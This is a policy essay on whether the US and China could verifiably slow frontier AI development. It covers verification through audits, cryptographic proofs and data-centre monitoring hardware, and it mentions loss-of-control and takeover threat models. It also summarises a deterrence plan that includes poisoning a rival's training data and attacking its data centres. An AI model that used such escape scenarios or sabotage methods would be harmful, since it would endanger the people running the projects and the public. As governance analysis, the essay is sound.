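*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect governments to tolerate a great deal of danger if falling behind seems unacceptable. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton set a far lower limit for the first atomic bomb, accepting no more than a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

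In the two-state model, a government that would race at any risk up to 10 per cent, even against a rival that held back, regards losing control as nine times as bad as winning is good. To adopt Compton's limit, it would have to regard losing control as about 333,000 times as bad.

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A player in an assurance game would answer this way, but so might someone who wanted to avoid the question.

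A country could hold back and still use AI. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to improve them more slowly, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". A country could also keep using the models it already had. It would risk falling behind its rivals, and how much that matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The research firm Rhodium Group says in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, that the fundamental question is whether models that build their successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage, or whether the effects would come gradually.

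This makes AI harder to give up than biological weapons. A disease that spreads uncontrollably is a worse weapon, whereas an AI that can rapidly improve itself is more valuable as well as more dangerous. Evidence of such self-improvement could therefore frighten a government and also lead it to develop AI faster. This premise is probably the hardest of the five to satisfy.

### Could engineers solve the problem instead?

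Nuclear states bought locks, sensors and better communications, and kept their weapons. Governments will be tempted to do the same with AI, paying for monitoring and secure test environments while development continues at full speed. Even Amodei (2026), a well-known advocate of slowing down, thinks engineering can work. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small".

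He replies that engineers need time. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, slowing down is part of an engineering solution. He does not say how anyone would know that the extra time had been enough.

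Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about AI improving itself at full speed, calling loss of control "highly likely and the default", partly because engineers cannot repeatedly test the later stages on a large scale without risking disaster. Nuclear locks were easier to design because a bomb does not become more capable every few months or learn how its lock works.

The nuclear record nonetheless suggests that governments will try engineering first and settle for a partial solution, as they did with imperfect warning systems.

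### What could inspectors check?

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and what it banned depended on the purpose of the work. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that nobody could verify compliance with such a treaty. They say the same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein in a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". According to their note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument from a conversation with one of them, and they edited it.

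Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. And because China is behind in both models and chips, it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, though the Soviet biological weapons programme would have been an even better example.

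Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, so a treaty could limit training instead of use. Inspectors would then not have to follow everything a model did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the computing power used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. It treats this limit as a stand-in for a better rule that researchers do not yet know how to define, such as international approval of the evidence that a system is safe. The limit is cruder, but inspectors can measure computing power without judging anyone's intentions.

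Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would require some of the same information. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including those "already in the wild" and those that Chinese companies reach through cloud services. To enforce this, Washington would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. They describe how poorly enforcement works now. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling is a serious problem for arms control, but it is also a problem for the policy they prefer.

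In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and ten colleagues study how the United States and China could check each other's promises. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they describe as complementary. Other proposals illustrate how each could work.

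Oversight depends on people, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report wrongdoing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that companies' reports on themselves cannot replace outside checks. Oversight could begin soonest, but foreign inspectors might learn secrets, and employees in China would take great risks by talking to them.

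Mathematical proofs reduce what inspectors see. As Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and share only the result, in a way that lets the other country confirm that it used the right program and data. This could ease the trade-off between checking compliance and keeping secrets, but it does not reveal an undeclared data centre.

Infrastructure means equipment in the data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network connections and record what the chips are doing. The operator commits to these records, and a computer cut off from all networks checks a random sample. This could show whether the chips were training a new model or only running an approved one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* includes, among the claims to check, that a company's internal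 research uses only a model that has passed certain tests.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* considers a combination of these methods workable, though it would need special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre for confidential calculations. The report describes verification as much less promising for AI in weapons, where close inspection faces severe political obstacles.

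None of this is ready for a treaty. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares AI with three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would have to develop secure, affordable inspection methods and build an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps later. This assumes that AI development continues to need thousands of specialised chips. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty signed today would rely too much on trust, but they have not shown that better inspections are impossible.

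### Would the companies comply?

The Trump administration has so far asked AI companies for voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, a company can abandon it as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

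China's difficulty is that, although the Party can give orders to any company, the officials who would enforce a treaty may have little reason to upset an industry their superiors want to grow. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law. It gives civil nuclear power as a more encouraging example, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections there alongside Chinese agencies. The precedent is limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, decides which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

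Both governments can act forcefully when they want to. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. They wanted to restrain a rival, but the government could also use its knowledge of the industry to restrain American companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the September accord binding. Amodei has asked for a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" on self-improvement.

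American voters might support a law to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Many of those who said too fast may be worried about jobs or electricity, so the poll is better evidence that a law would be popular than that people fear losing control.

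Rules that bound only companies would also leave out secret government projects. The worst violator of the Biological Weapons Convention was a state, the Soviet Union, which hid part of its weapons programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments will restrain themselves by agreement, so their plan relies on threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under the plan, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals have a reason to act whether or not they think the project is safe, because an AI that escapes control endangers them and one that obeys its owner lets the owner dominate them.

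The attacks would escalate gradually. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt the training data or the model itself so that the finished system performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the centre with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The project's owner would struggle to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

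This plan needs less agreement than any treaty. A frightened government can threaten a rival that feels no fear, which solves the problem of a sceptical state that would race whatever its rival did. But the plan assumes that each side can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre and knows what the other would regard as intolerable. It also assumes that sabotage works and that the victim will accept its losses without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. They compare the agreement not to fortify to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.

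The least violent attacks make poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable enough to hide covert sabotage, but a government that blames its own engineers for a failure has no new reason to fear its rival. A government could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate. Stuxnet, which they use as a model, damaged Iran's centrifuges but did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

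A state might also attack too early. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an AI project could approach dominance gradually, and a rival that waited for certainty might wait too long. Vulnerable missiles put the same pressure on leaders during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections would relieve it, and they do not want the standoff to last for decades. Their alternative to a treaty would therefore need much of what a treaty would need, including inspections.

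### Chips in exchange for a slowdown

In his first essay, Amodei asked Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing and to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Cold War history is another obstacle. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls mentioning Soviet-American nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

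Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, begin from this objection. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious target is China's access to computing power. If Beijing expected to fall much further behind without an agreement, a slowdown on equal terms would look better than racing, even to officials not especially afraid of AI.

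The strength of this threat would depend on China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement could raise the American advantage in computing power from six times to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 the advantage could reach seventeen times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or fall to five times if it grows quickly. Washington's best chance to bargain might therefore come soon. Beijing is already trying to rely less on American chips. Reuters reported that Bessent told CNBC Beijing had ordered few H200s while it built its own supply chain, though he thought China was many years behind.

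The plan also requires the United States to give something up, because Beijing has no reason to slow down in return for chips if it thinks Washington will withhold them anyway. Amodei wants to keep the export controls during negotiations, while Dodge and Hochberg would keep them permanently and refuse any deal. American supporters of pacing tend to argue that their country can safely slow down only if China does too. If they also insist on keeping the whole American lead, they are asking for the arrangement that Goldstein and Salib think China will reject.

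In September China denounced Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, which also raises a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's claim in July that Beijing had a "strong preference" for AI arms control because it would benefit. China may want a different agreement, without the restrictions on chips. That would suggest that it cares at least as much about catching up as about keeping AI under control.

### A treaty against superintelligence

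The most ambitious proposal is for governments to agree to ban superintelligence, at least until they know how to control it. They would have to define when development must stop, probably by measuring computing power and testing for dangerous abilities, and let inspectors look for hidden projects. All five premises would have to be true for as long as the ban lasted.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking and operating without human help. They also think each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and does not want to lose its benefits, but says Anthropic would stop if it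 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can answer part of this. The ban would leave existing AI in use, and states find it easier to give up what they do not have. They banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, and so far nobody has made mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria offer almost no benefit, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases and win wars. A limit on computing power would also become less effective if developers learned to get the same results with less of it, so governments would have to revise the treaty regularly, and they might no longer be equally afraid.

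### From an incident channel to a halt

The possible measures differ greatly in what they would cost.

| Measure | What a state gives up | Nearest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Some secrecy and pride | 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents | Agreed, though the details are unclear |
| Shared safety tests and joint research on verification | Some technical secrets | 1971 promise to improve nuclear safeguards | Good |
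| Containment and outside evaluators at home | Money and some delay | Locks on American nuclear weapons | Good, since neither side has to wait for the other |
| A slowdown if agreed warning signs appear | Speed, but only in an emergency | The end of airborne alert after the Thule crash | Possible after a frightening incident |
| Verified limits on the pace of development | Part of a lead, or the chance to catch up | Treaties limiting nuclear forces | Poor without inspections and a bargain over chips |
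| A halt | Most of the expected benefits of more advanced AI | Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons | Very poor at present |

The precedents favour the measures near the top, which make AI safer without requiring a state to give up its position. Specialists expected little more than such measures from the September summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement, while Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opportunity for cooperation on the most dangerous risks but not for a sweeping slowdown. The incident channel was roughly what Campbell had described.

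A slowdown that begins only when agreed warning signs appear may be the most promising step beyond that. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Leaders who doubt the danger can agree to this easily because they expect never to use the brakes. The weakness is that they would have to slow down just when AI was advancing fastest and its rewards looked closest. The United States could end airborne alert more easily because its other forces could already survive an attack.

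A serious accident could change what governments are willing to accept, but they would also need a plan. The superpowers were able to sign the test-ban treaty within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because they had been negotiating since 1958. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The United States and China could begin that work without slowing AI development. Without it, they might respond to an accident with a treaty as hard to verify as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.
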